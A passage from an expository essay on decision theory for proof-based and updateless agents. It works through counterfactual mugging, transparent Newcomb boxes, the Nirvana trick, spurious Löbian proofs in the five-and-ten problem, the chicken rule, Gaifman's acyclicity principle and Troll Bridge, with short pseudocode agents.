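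One could treat every perfect predictor as having a tiny error rate. As p approaches 1, the two payoffs approach $1,000 and $0, which are the payoffs with a perfect Omega, so the ranking of the two policies does not change. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* considers this fix but objects that an agent may reasonably want to treat perfect and nearly perfect predictors differently. In the mugging, a payer can lose $100 at p = 0.9999 but not at p = 1, which would matter to an agent that could not afford the loss.

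### Suspecting a simulation

The agent might instead reject the statement that Omega is asking for $100, and conclude that its current run is a simulation Omega is using to make its prediction. If the agent assigns probability q to being in the simulation, it can have an ordinary causal reason to pay. In the simulation, paying causes Omega to award $1,000, and outside it, paying loses $100. If the agent assumes that its other run would refuse, paying is better when 1000q > 100(1 − q), or q > 1/11.

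The agent also has to care about the money its real counterpart gets, and Omega has to make predictions by running the agent. Forum readers disagreed about the second condition. One pointed out that we can predict that water on a fire will boil without simulating its 10²³ molecules. Another replied that Omega must reproduce everything that could affect the decision. For example, an agent might base its answer on a physics experiment in the room, and Omega would then have to predict the experiment's result too. But this only shows that some agents are hard to predict. If an agent's code contains the line "if asked, pay", Omega can predict the agent by reading that line.

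The reader with the water example also objected that if Omega asks simulated agents for money and some of them pay, then Omega does not ask only agents it predicts would refuse. The rule is then "ask if you predict a refusal, or if this is a simulation", which is a different problem.

### Choosing a policy before the input arrives

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every input the agent might receive. In the mugging, only one input calls for an answer, so there are two policies. The program below calculates the payoff of each policy and returns the action that the better one assigns.

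```
def world(policy):
    prediction = policy["asked"]       # Omega is never wrong
    if prediction == "pay":
        return 1000                    # award, no request
    if policy["asked"] == "pay":
        return -100                    # no policy reaches this line
    return 0                           # asked, and refuses

def A(observation):
    policies = [{"asked": "pay"}, {"asked": "refuse"}]
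    best = max(policies, key=world)
    return best[observation]
```

A("asked") returns "pay". The program uses its observation only in the last line, to look up the answer, and never adds "Omega is asking me" to its premises. It can therefore pay while still assuming Omega's rule and perfect accuracy, with no assumption about whether a request has happened. It also doesn't need to assume anything about whether it is being simulated, because the answer is the same either way.

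Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* (UDT) works similarly. It evaluates a response by its expected payoff over all the worlds the agent considered possible before the observation. The agent can still learn from ordinary evidence, because its action for "smoke in the kitchen" usually affects the payoff only in worlds where there is smoke, so the choice depends on those worlds. If no possible world produces some input and no predictor examines the response to it, as with W and f(1), any response will do. In the mugging, however, the response to an impossible input is worth $1,000.

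A forum participant questioned why the agent believes the rules but treats the request only as an input, when it learns both from Omega. The designer of the program above made that choice by writing the rules into `world` and leaving the request to `observation`, though nothing in Omega's words distinguishes the two. The participant also thought that this approach changes the original question, which was what to do after hearing a statement about oneself.

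*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* notes that an agent that receives an input it has proved impossible may have a wrong model, and that a policy at least gives it a definite response. That response can still be a poor one. The program A would give $100 to anyone who claimed to be Omega, because `world` contains no impostors. If the designer adds a probability r that the agent instead meets an impostor who asks everyone, paying is worth 1000(1 − r) − 100r and refusing is still worth nothing, so paying is better only if r is below 10/11.

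### When the agent can see into the boxes

The *transparent* version of Newcomb's problem, which forum writers credit to Gary Drescher, has the same structure. The agent faces two transparent boxes, a small one containing $1,000 and a large one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the large one. Under Drescher's rule, Omega fills the large box exactly when it predicts that the agent would take only the large box on seeing both full. What the agent would do on seeing the large box empty does not affect Omega's choice.

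*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* also considers a rule that examines the opposite case. Here Omega leaves the large box empty exactly when it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The two rules give these payoffs when Omega is perfect:

| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Omega examines the full case | Omega examines the empty case |
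|---|---|---|---|
| take the large box only | take the large box only | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| take the large box only | take both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| take both | take the large box only | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| take both | take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Under Drescher's rule, an agent that would take both full boxes can prove that it will never see them. Under the other rule, the best policy includes taking only the large box when it is empty. This looks absurd, but an agent with that policy never sees an empty box, for the same reason that a paying agent never hears Omega's request. The problem statement therefore has to specify which case Omega examines, because otherwise the policy in the third row could earn either nothing or more than a million.

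### Unlimited reward for contradicting a prediction

In the program A, the world takes the policy as an explicit argument. Many learning algorithms cannot represent this, because they model an environment as responding to the agent's actions and containing no information about its policy. Vanessa Kosoy's *Nirvana trick* gets around this limitation. It is part of *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning and decision that she developed with a collaborator who writes as Diffractor. In this theory, a hypothesis can be a set of environments without probabilities. The agent calculates each policy's expected payoff in every environment in the set and chooses the policy whose lowest expected payoff is highest.

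The trick replaces one environment that depends on the agent's policy with many that do not. Each new environment contains a fixed prediction that the agent will follow a particular policy. If the agent ever acts against that prediction, it receives unlimited reward, called "Nirvana". A branch with unlimited reward is never the worst case, so an agent that plans for the worst case ignores it.

Two environments are enough to model the mugging. In the first, the prediction is "pays" and the agent receives $1,000 without being asked. In the second, the prediction is "refuses" and Omega asks for $100. The agent gets $1,000 in the first environment whether its policy is to pay or refuse. In the second, it gets Nirvana if it pays and nothing if it refuses. Its worst result is therefore $1,000 if it pays and nothing if it refuses, so it chooses to pay.

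The simple version of the trick fails on Drescher's boxes. Suppose the agent would take only the large box if it were full and both boxes if it were empty. In the environment that predicts the agent would take both boxes if the large one were full, the large box is empty. The agent therefore never has a chance to contradict the prediction, and it receives $1,000 instead of Nirvana, so its worst result is no better than that of an agent that always takes both. In the mugging, by contrast, the false prediction leads to the request that lets the agent contradict it.

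Adding a little noise can fix this. If Omega sometimes fills the box by accident, the agent has some chance of contradicting the false prediction, and any positive chance of unlimited reward keeps that environment from being the worst case. Kosoy and Diffractor say that a more elaborate version with infinite reward covers every problem in which the payoff depends on the policy, although the mathematics is less elegant. They also describe a version with a finite reward at every later step, which fits learning theory better but covers fewer problems.

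The trick depends on planning for the worst case. An agent that averaged over the environments would instead seek out any chance of contradicting a prediction, because unlimited reward would dominate the average. An agent that tosses a coin to decide also has some chance of contradicting any fixed prediction about that decision, which gives it an infinite expected payoff. Kosoy and Diffractor therefore restrict the agent to deterministic policies.

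A critic on the forum called the infinite reward an artificial intervention that only returns the answer its designer put in. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses a version without the infinite reward, in which the probabilities of the outcomes may add up to less than 1 and the remainder is the probability of a logical contradiction. If the agent acts against the prediction, the model returns ⊥ and that branch ends. The agent minimizes its greatest expected loss, and a branch that has ended adds no loss.

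The post applies this to the coin version of the mugging, with a $100 request on heads and a possible $10,000 on tails. It scales losses so that receiving $10,000 counts as 0, paying $100 counts as 1, and getting nothing counts as about 0.99. If the environment predicts a refusal, a paying agent contradicts that prediction on heads, so half of the probability disappears. On tails it gets nothing, so its expected loss is about 0.495. If the environment correctly predicts payment, its expected loss is 0.5. The greatest expected loss is therefore 0.5 for a paying agent and about 0.99 for a refusing agent, so paying is better. The contradictions rule out false predictions about the agent and do not make its beliefs inconsistent.

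### Is it rational to pay once the request has arrived?

The calculations so far compare policies, but someone who has just heard the request might think this is the wrong comparison. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* makes this objection about a similar case, in which a blackmailer threatens to reveal a secret that would ruin you unless you pay $1. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, recommends refusing, because the blackmailer would probably have left a known refuser alone. Schwarz finds this advice insane, because you are already being blackmailed and no choice you make now can change that. By Schwarz's reasoning, you should also refuse to pay in the mugging, since Omega has already decided to ask and refusing saves $100.

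A reader replied that the cases where functional decision theory does worse are nearly all logically impossible, since a perfect blackmailer would never threaten a refuser. Schwarz answered that his predictors are highly reliable but fallible. Fallibility matters in the mugging too. With p = 0.99, take 10,000 payers and 10,000 refusers. Omega asks about 100 of the payers, who lose $100 each, and 9,900 of the refusers, who lose nothing. Refusers do better among the agents Omega asks, but across all agents, payers average $989 and refusers $10. If Omega is perfect, it never asks a payer, so there are no asked payers to compare with the refusers.

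Forum writers defend paying by asking who "you" refers to. One of them argued that an agent facing blackmail may be the real agent or only a hypothetical version that the blackmailer considered, and that the agent's decision determines which one it is. Schwarz replied that he is certain he is the real version of himself and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. His reply is convincing for a person but weaker for a program like A, which returns the same answer to "asked" in Omega's prediction and in a real request, and whose code may have no way to tell the two apart.

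A designer has a simpler reason to choose by policy. *Counterfactual Mugging* notes that an agent that knew about the coin puzzle's deal in advance could sign a contract to lose $1,000 if it refused to pay. But the agent hears of the deal only after the toss, too late to sign. A designer can write the response into the program beforehand, without a contract. Schwarz accepts that it makes sense for an engineer to consider which situations an agent's dispositions will lead it into. He adds that the best design depends on the environment, since someone might punish agents for using functional decision theory. An engineer could also change what the agent wants instead of its decision rule. An agent that hated giving in to blackmail more than it feared ruin would refuse by ordinary reasoning.

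Another critic objected that the argument from averages is circular, because the average includes the outcomes whose relevance is in dispute once the request has arrived. The criticism is fair if the average is supposed to prove that paying is rational at that moment, and Schwarz says that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. The criticism is weaker against a designer who must choose the program's response to "asked" before anyone knows what Omega will do, and who wants the program to earn as much as possible.

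## Stopping an agent from being misled by proofs about its own decision

The program that answers Omega in the mugging can run `world` on each policy, because its designer wrote `world` to take a policy as an argument. The agent in the five-and-ten problem has no such function, so it has to compare the two bills by proving conditionals about its own output, and at least one of those conditionals will have a false antecedent.

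### How the agent comes to take the five

Demski and Garrabrant use an agent that takes the ten by default and looks for a reason to take the five:

```
def A():
    for proof in PA_proofs(max_length = N):
        if proof ends in "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)" and x > y:
            return 5
    return 10
```

Here x and y can be 0, 5 or 10, and U pays out whichever bill A takes. A takes the five whenever N is large enough, although one would expect the search to fail and A to reach its last line, since the ten is worth more. Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

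1. Suppose PA proves P and A's search reaches the proof. Since 5 > 0, A returns 5. (If A had already found another proof with x > y, it would have returned 5 then.)
2. If A returns 5, U returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. If A returns 5, "A() = 10" is false, so the second half of P is true as a material conditional.
4. So if PA proves P, P is true. This reasoning uses only the text of A and U, and PA can follow it, so PA proves □P → P.
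5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
6. A finds a proof and returns 5.

The first four steps show only that a proof of P would make P true. Löb's theorem then implies that P has a proof.

PA remains consistent. It also proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10", but the two conflicting conditionals together refute only the assumption that A takes the ten, and A does not take it. Every sentence that PA proves is true, and the proof contains no mistake. Giving the agent more time does not help, because a longer search still includes the same proof.

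Step 1 skips a detail about the limit N. The statement □P means that a proof of some length exists, but A reads only proofs up to length N. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) handles this with a version of Löb's theorem for programs with a limit on proof length. The proof of this version is structured much like the ordinary one and relies only on the programs' ability to find proofs of a certain length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) builds a framework for such programs in the proof assistant Lean. One of its examples is DupocBot, which cooperates with another program only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the other program will cooperate with it. When DupocBot meets its own copy, both find the proof and cooperate for large k, even though each seems to be waiting for a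 proof about the other.

The proof that makes two DupocBots cooperate is self-fulfilling in the same way as the proof of P, but its result is good. P causes trouble in the five-and-ten problem because half of it is about an option that A then rejects, so A never finds out that taking the ten pays 10.

### A program that supplies the misleading proof

Demski and Garrabrant's agent is lopsided, since a proof can only ever persuade it to take the five. Vladimir Slepnev, who devised the original proof-searching agent, gave an example in which the agent would accept a proof in favour of either action. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. (UDT is updateless decision theory.) The example separates the agent from the program that finds its proofs:

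```
def U():
    if A(Q()) == 1: return 5
    return 10

def A(proof):
    if proof is a valid proof, for some a and u, of
       "A(Q()) = a → U() = u, and A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u":
        return a
    otherwise choose in some other way

def Q():
    search through all proofs for a proof of X, and return it
```

A checks the proof it receives and acts only if the proof is valid and shows that some action is best. Let X be the sentence "if A(Q()) = 1 then U() = 5, and if A(Q()) ≠ 1 then U() ≤ 5". X is provable in PA even though U pays 10 for any action other than 1. If X has a proof, Q finds it and gives it to A, A returns 1, and U returns 5. Both halves of X are then true, the second because its antecedent is false. PA can formalize this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves X, and A returns 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

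The function Q is included because a proof cannot contain a complete copy of itself, so it cannot mention A's output on that proof by quoting the proof in full. It can instead mention the output of a short program that generates the proof.

Slepnev concludes that an agent of this type can't safely accept proofs from just any source that guarantees their validity, because valid proofs can lead it to arbitrary actions. A designer therefore can't protect the agent just by putting a proof checker between it and the searcher, since the checker would reject only invalid proofs.

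Q was built to do harm, but a designer can get a similar result by accident. Suppose someone adds a long computation to U just before the line that returns 10. The natural proof that the other action is best must now work through that computation, which makes it longer, while the length of the spurious proof for action 1 hardly changes because it can ignore that branch of U. A searcher that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then reach the spurious proof first. Demski and Garrabrant likewise point out that searching for short proofs first works in the plain five-and-ten problem, where the natural proofs are very short, but that spurious proofs don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict.

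Slepnev also considers a version of U in which the slow branch returns 0 instead of 10. Action 1 is then the better choice, and the agent may choose it because of the same spurious proof. Someone who tested the agent only on this version would see it choose correctly.

### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov, another participant in these discussions, proposed a remedy: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether its theory proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action at once. Forum writers call this "playing chicken with the universe", and the instruction is called the *chicken rule*.

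*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) shows how the rule works in Newcomb's problem. A closed box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An open box contains $1,000. Action 1 is to take only the closed box, and action 2 is to take both.

```
def U():
    closed = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0        # the prediction
    opened = 1000
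    return closed if A() == 1 else closed + opened   # the action
```

U calls A twice, once to predict and once to act, so the prediction is always right. The agent has a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether a given program ever stops. To find out whether a theory S proves some sentence, A asks the oracle whether a program that searches for a proof of that sentence in S would stop. This removes any limit on proof length. A then follows three steps:

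1. If S proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a payoff u such that S proves A() = a → U() = u. If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

S proves A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and A() = 2 → U() = 1,000. Both follow from U's text alone, provided S assumes that A returns the same answer each time U calls it. Slepnev then shows that S proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose S proved A() = 1 → U() = 42. U() cannot be both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would also prove A() ≠ 1. In step 1, A would then take an action that S had proved it would not take, so S would have proved something false, which a sound theory can't do. The same argument rules out a wrong payoff for action 2. Step 2 therefore finds only the payoffs $1,000,000 and $1,000, and A takes just the closed box.

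If the theory S is sound, the rule is never triggered, because S contains no proof for the agent to act against. Like a payer's answer to Omega's request, the rule specifies a response to something that does not happen, and it matters because of what would follow if it did.

The guarantee is available to the designer but not to the agent. A commenter asked whether S could prove that it proves no other payoffs, and Slepnev confirmed that it could not. An inconsistent theory proves every payoff, so if S proved that it doesn't prove some payoff, it would also prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out if S is consistent.

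Step 2 is also demanding. Another commenter suggested assigning a value of 0 to any action without a provable payoff, so the agent wouldn't have to give up. Slepnev agreed that this would work but was reluctant to call the resulting choice optimal. Actions without provable payoffs are common in games between agents with different payoffs, and he had no good solution for those games.

### A guard of finite length

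Nobody can build a halting oracle. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov 2012) describes a version of the rule for an agent that is an ordinary program and lists proofs in order of length. In Newcomb's problem, the two correct conditionals have short proofs that use only U's text. Let L be the length of the longer proof. Once the agent has listed all proofs up to length L, it has both conditionals and can decide, so it needs protection from proofs about its own decision only until then.

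Nesov's first guard runs the search for N steps, enough to cover all proofs up to length L. If the search finds a proof that the agent will not take some action, the agent takes that action. This stops the agent from predicting its own decision too early, but a spurious conditional might still have a proof shorter than L even though the proof that the agent won't take the action is longer. Nesov fixes this with a larger guard M.

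1. "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000" has a proof no longer than L.
2. Suppose "A() = 1 → U() = 0" also has a proof no longer than L.
3. Putting the two proofs together and adding a few lines gives a proof of A() ≠ 1, only slightly longer than 2L.
4. If M covers proofs of that length, the guard finds this one or an earlier one like it, and the agent takes an action that the theory has proved it will not take.
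5. The theory has then proved something false, which a sound theory cannot do. So the supposition in line 2 is wrong.

An agent with this guard could look like this:

```
def A():
    for proof in PA_proofs(max_length = M):     # M: a little over 2L
        if proof ends in "A() ≠ a":
            return a
    value = {}
    for proof in PA_proofs(max_length = L):
        if proof ends in "A() = a → U() = u" and a not in value:
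            value[a] = u
    return the action with the highest value
```

The second loop keeps the first payoff it finds for each action, which would be risky without the guard. PA still proves which actions A does not take, but those proofs are longer than M. The guard takes a lot of computation, because the number of candidate texts of length 2L is roughly the square of the number of length L.

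The designer also has to know L. A commenter, endoself, pointed out that the size of the guard is part of the agent's text, so increasing it could lengthen the proofs about the agent and therefore increase L. Nesov accepted that this can happen, though it doesn't in Newcomb's problem, where the natural proofs don't depend on what is inside A. The designer needs an upper bound on L that still holds after M has been set. If a natural proof only quotes A's text, increasing M would barely lengthen it, because writing a larger M takes only a few more digits. But if the natural proof had to include every step of the guard's run, it would be longer than M for every choice of M, and no guard would be large enough.

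### Does disobeying a proof make the theory inconsistent?

If an agent responds to a proof that it will not do something by doing it, it seems to make the theorem false and its own theory inconsistent. A participant in a forum thread on causal decision theory raised this worry first about an agent without the chicken rule. Suppose the system proves that the agent will take one box, then proves that taking two boxes pays $10¹⁰, so the agent takes two. The participant argued that the first theorem is now false and the system is therefore inconsistent.

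Nesov replied that if we know the system is consistent, this argument shows that the story can't happen. Running the agent adds no axioms, so it can't change whether the system is consistent. If the system has proved that the agent will take one box, then whatever it proves about taking two must lead the agent to take one. For example, it might prove that if the agent takes two boxes, it gets minus $300. This would be absurd advice, but the statement is true because the agent doesn't take two boxes.

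The participant then asked whether, under the chicken rule, the system would become inconsistent as soon as it proved that the agent would take one box. Nesov answered that the system is sound, so it contains no such proof for the agent to find before it decides.

His first answer relied on consistency and his second on soundness. Slepnev ran into the same distinction when he wrote that an agent that played chicken would make S inconsistent. He changed the word to "unsound" after a reader named Misha objected. Another commenter explained that S is inconsistent only if it proves both A() = a and A() ≠ a. When A returns a, A() ≠ a is false, but it doesn't follow that S proves A() = a.

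If an ordinary program, one without an oracle, returns a, then PA proves A() = a. If PA also proved A() ≠ a, PA would be inconsistent. The finite guard belongs to an ordinary program, so its designer can assume that PA is consistent instead of making Nesov's stronger assumption of soundness.

The oracle changes this because A's output can depend on the answer "no, S does not prove that". If the answer is yes, a proof exists that S can check, but if it is no, there may be nothing finite to check. *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (Nisan, 2012) writes out Slepnev's proofs with the agent as a formula of arithmetic instead of a program. In a comment, Nisan explained that PA would prove the agent's choice if the agent were computable, but does not prove what this agent chooses.

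Suppose that A checks action 1 first and then action 2, and that S can describe the oracle's answers in arithmetic.

If S proves A() ≠ 1, it also proves that it has such a proof. S then proves from A's text that A() = 1, which contradicts the first result, so S is inconsistent.

If S proves A() ≠ 2 but not A() ≠ 1, A returns 2, so S has proved something false. To prove that A returns 2, S would have to prove that A got past its first check, which means proving that S does not prove A() ≠ 1. That would again be a proof of S's own consistency, which a consistent S can't give. S may therefore still be consistent, even though it has proved A() ≠ 2.

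PA⁺, Peano arithmetic with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, is a theory of this kind. Writing □⁺ for "PA⁺ proves", it gives the following proof about an agent that uses PA⁺ as its S:

1. □⁺⊥ (a theorem of PA⁺)
2. □⁺(A() ≠ 1) (from line 1, since an inconsistent theory proves everything)
3. A() = 1 (from line 2 and A's text)
4. A() ≠ 2 (from line 3)

If PA is consistent, however, so is PA⁺, and since PA⁺ proves A() = 1, it does not prove A() ≠ 1. When A runs, the oracle therefore answers no to the first check. It answers yes to the second because of line 4, so A returns 2. Lines 3 and 4 are both false, but they do not make PA⁺ inconsistent. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

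Nisan's proof needs less than full soundness. It shows that his agent never plays chicken if PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" is a consistent theory. The corresponding condition fails for PA⁺, because PA⁺ proves its own inconsistency, which contradicts the added axiom "PA⁺ is consistent". But the agent with the finite guard is an ordinary program, so the consistency of PA⁺ is enough to keep the guard from firing, and the agent takes only the closed box.

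### Choosing the order of the search

The argument that led the agent to take the five depended on PA being able to prove which proofs the agent would find and act on. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, sets out a similar argument line by line and marks the steps that go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds it". Those steps need information about the order of the agent's search. If they were allowed regardless of that order, the same derivation with the five and the ten swapped would also prove that the agent takes the ten, and PA would be inconsistent.

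Benson-Tilsen then works out what happens when the order is simple and PA can prove facts about it. The agent has an oracle and, for each action, a list of possible payoffs. It goes down each list, asks whether PA proves that the action has that payoff, and records the first payoff for which the answer is yes. If PA has refuted the action, it proves every payoff for it, so the agent records whichever payoff comes first on the list. Otherwise it records the true payoff. The agent's choice therefore depends only on the true payoffs and the first entries on the lists. Here are three cases for the five-and-ten problem:

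| First payoff tested for the five | First payoff tested for the ten | Agent takes | What PA proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | the five | A() ≠ 10, so the agent records 0 for the ten |
| 0 | 1 | the ten | A() ≠ 5, so the agent records 0 for the five |
| 100 | 100 | the ten | Neither, so the agent records 5 and 10 |

In the top row, suppose PA proves A() ≠ 10. The agent then records 0 for the ten and either 1 or 5 for the five, so it takes the five, and A() ≠ 10 is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves A() ≠ 10. In the middle row, the agent chooses correctly because of a spurious proof about the five. In the bottom row, the agent would record a payoff of 100 for any action that PA had proved it would not take. It would then take such an action, which is impossible if PA is sound.

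Testing the highest possible payoff first has the same effect as the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for this class of agents, no other order guarantees the best available action whatever the true payoffs are. The original agent achieves the same effect without an explicit rule because it completes its search and keeps the highest payoff it has proved, so a spurious proof could not make it take the five.

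Benson-Tilsen still finds the strategy unsatisfactory, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own program would keep the rule. The result covers only agents that reason by proof with an oracle, in worlds where the payoff depends only on the agent's action. Extending the rule to agents that assign probabilities is harder, and even for proof-based agents it can fail when the agent considers what breaking the rule would imply about its own logic.

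Other attempts to do without the rule have had the same problem. The participant who questioned Nesov thought that an agent should be allowed to know its decision in advance. He proposed that the agent look through U for every function call it can prove equal to its own output, replace those calls with a variable, and try each action in the resulting function. Another participant compared this to an earlier idea in which the agent looks for any function of its output that provably equals U's payoff. In Newcomb's problem, this agent might first find the constant function "return 1000", conclude that its choice makes no difference, and take both boxes. U then returns 1,000, so the constant function does equal U's payoff.

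### Needing only one proof

An agent that does not compare payoffs can avoid the problem. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* describes such an agent, due to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, which takes an action a only if it has proved "if I take a, the goal is achieved". Taking a makes the antecedent true, so if the agent's theory is sound, the goal is achieved. The agent never needs a conditional about an action it rejects, so it can't be misled by one that is true only because the action isn't taken.

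Suppose the goal is to get at least $7. A proof of "if A() = 5, then U() ≥ 7" would lead the agent to take the five and get $5, so the theory would have proved something false. A sound theory proves nothing false, so it can only prove that taking the ten meets the goal. If the goal is to get at least $4, both actions meet it, and the agent takes whichever it finds a proof for first. This agent may therefore take the five, but only because $5 meets the goal its designer set.

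Fallenstein points out that the problem returns under a natural compromise for practical agents, which can seldom prove that any action is the best one. A "meliorizer" has a fallback action and departs from it only if it proves that another action yields more. That proof relies on a conditional about what the fallback would yield, and the agent then doesn't take the fallback. If the fallback is taking the $10, the agent may prove "if I take the $10, I get $1", take the $5 instead, and make the conditional true by not taking the $10. Demski and Garrabrant's agent, with the $10 as its default, has this structure. So do many ordinary safety designs, which keep the current plan unless something is provably better.

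### Gaifman's ban on circular reasons

Philosophers discussed agents that reason from their own choices before anyone wrote a proof-searching agent. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, compares such reasoning to the liar paradox, in which a sentence asserts its own falsehood. In one of his puzzles, Adam can take one box and get $10 or two boxes and get $20. A perfectly reliable Mr. Z. promises him another $100 if he chooses irrationally. If Adam takes one box to get the bonus, his choice is rational, so he gets no bonus. The same happens if he takes two boxes to get it. Whatever he chooses, he then has a reason to prefer the alternative.

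In another puzzle, Clive wants to borrow $1,000 from Eve and promises to repay it with $500 interest. Cassandra, an expert with a good record, warns Eve not to lend the money but predicts that she will. Eve values full repayment at 13, repayment without interest at 7, and loss of the money at −16. She gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while Cassandra gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If Eve puts a weight of 0.8 on Cassandra's opinion, lending is worth −0.86, so she should refuse. But refusing would falsify Cassandra's prediction that Eve will lend. If Eve then reduces the weight to 0.7, lending is worth 0.36, so she should lend. Lending would confirm the prediction and raise Cassandra's weight again.

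Gaifman blocks both puzzles with an *acyclicity principle*. An agent's reasons for a choice may refer to the available options but not, in any essential way, to its choosing among them. He makes an exception for choices meant to signal something to another person. Adam has to leave the bonus out of his reasoning, so he takes both boxes for $20. Eve may use Cassandra's warning but not the prediction about herself, so she refuses the loan. Gaifman derives two older proposals from the principle. Isaac Levi held that an agent cannot know what it will choose while it is still deliberating, and Wolfgang Spohn held that an agent should not assign probabilities to its own choices.

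The agent that takes the five violates this principle. Its reason is that the ten would pay nothing, which is supported only by the fact that it takes the five. Gaifman would tell the agent to discard such a reason, and the chicken rule prevents the reason from arising. Levi holds that an option the agent has ruled out is no longer available to it, whereas an agent with the chicken rule takes an option if it proves that it won't.

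The principle is also more permissive than the rule in one respect. Gaifman describes a friend who knows his preferences, calculates faster than he does, and tells him which option he will choose. He sees nothing incoherent in accepting this and stopping his own calculation, because he has already decided to take whichever option the calculation favours. An agent with the chicken rule would respond to a proof of the same fact by doing something else. Nesov took a similar view to Gaifman's in the thread on causal decision theory. He said that an agent may know its decision as long as it does not use that knowledge to construct the decision in a way that defeats its purpose. The chicken rule excludes harmless uses of such knowledge along with harmful ones, because it is much easier to check for a proof of A() ≠ a than to check how the agent would use it.

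A commenter on Slepnev's oracle model suggested something like applying Gaifman's principle directly, by having the agent reject proofs that depend on its own choice. The correct conditionals in Newcomb's problem follow from U's text without any knowledge of A, so perhaps the agent should trust conditionals proved in that way. But an agent does not always receive U neatly divided into itself and everything else. It may have to discover that some scrambled piece of code is equivalent to its own, which requires reasoning about its own text. The commenter also suggested rejecting a conditional if there is a shorter proof that its antecedent is false or its consequent true. Slepnev replied that someone could rig the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, so the test would depend on how the system orders its proofs.

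The two approaches disagree about the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Douglas Hofstadter argued that two rational players in the same position will make the same choice, so each should cooperate. Gaifman rejects this argument as circular, because each player's reason refers to its own choosing. He adds that a player who keeps reasoning this way will conclude that the other is going to cooperate, and will then defect. Two copies of a proof-searching agent can follow Hofstadter's argument without going on to defect. Each can prove "if I cooperate, the other cooperates", because both run the same program. With the chicken rule and a sound theory, neither can prove that the other will cooperate before making its own decision, because that would also prove that it will not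 defect itself.

Nesov suggested that controlling an event may mean being unable to predict it outright but able to predict it given each of one's own possible actions. He tried to extend the idea to Newcomb's problem with a predictor much weaker than the agent. The agent can simulate such a predictor and learn its prediction, so it assumes the same prediction whichever action it considers. Taking both boxes then always looks $1,000 better, and the predictor, expecting this, leaves the closed box empty. Nesov proposed that the agent take both boxes if it proves, within a limited number of steps, that the predictor expects it to take one. The agent would then be unable to find such a proof before deciding, and might become simple enough for the predictor to predict. He listed proving that this works as an open problem. Wei Dai asked how an agent would know which parts of the world to make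 unpredictable to itself, and Nesov answered that he was not proposing a complete decision algorithm.

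## When acting would show that the agent's own logic is inconsistent

The chicken rule worked in Newcomb's problem because the agent could prove each action's utility from the world's text alone. Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which the agent has no such proof for the better action, because that action's utility depends on whether the agent's own theory is consistent. Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* explains Eisenstat's results with a story. An agent can reach its destination by crossing a bridge or by wading through a stream. A troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses it "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. A safe crossing has a utility of 10, wading 0 and the explosion −10.

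### The proof that crossing is fatal

In the simplest version, the dumb reason is an inconsistency in PA, the agent's theory.

```
def U():
    if A() == "cross":
        if PA proves "0 = 1": return -10     # the troll blows up the bridge
        return 10
    return 0

def A():
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10":
        return "cross"
    return "stay"                            # stay off the bridge and wade
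```

Both programs need a halting oracle, since neither limits proof length. Demski's agent searches for proofs about every action-payoff pair and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. The shorter program above makes the same choice, because staying provably yields 0 and only a proof of 10 could make crossing look better. It also has the chicken rule built in, because if PA proved that A does not cross, PA would also prove every payoff for crossing, including 10, and A would cross.

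Let C be the sentence "A() = cross" and let X be "if C, then U() = −10". PA can carry out the following reasoning up to line 9.

1. Suppose PA proves X.
2. Suppose C, so the agent crosses.
3. Then PA proves "if C, then U() = 10", because A crosses only if PA proves this.
4. PA now proves two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves not-C (from lines 1 and 3).
5. PA also proves C, because it can verify the proof from line 3 and work out from A's text that A crosses.
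6. So PA is inconsistent (from lines 4 and 5). Here "I cross" has turned into "my logic is inconsistent".
7. The troll blows up the bridge, and U() = −10 (from line 6 and U's text).
8. So if C, then U() = −10, which is X (dropping the assumption in line 2).
9. So if PA proves X, then X is true (dropping the assumption in line 1).
10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

If PA also proved that crossing yields 10, A would cross, and PA would prove both payoffs outright, which would make PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, A finds no reason to cross and wades instead.

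Demski's version first assumes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem inside that assumption. A commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general, because "if A, then □B → B" doesn't imply "if A, then B". Assuming first that PA proves X, as above, avoids this problem because line 9 then depends on no assumption.

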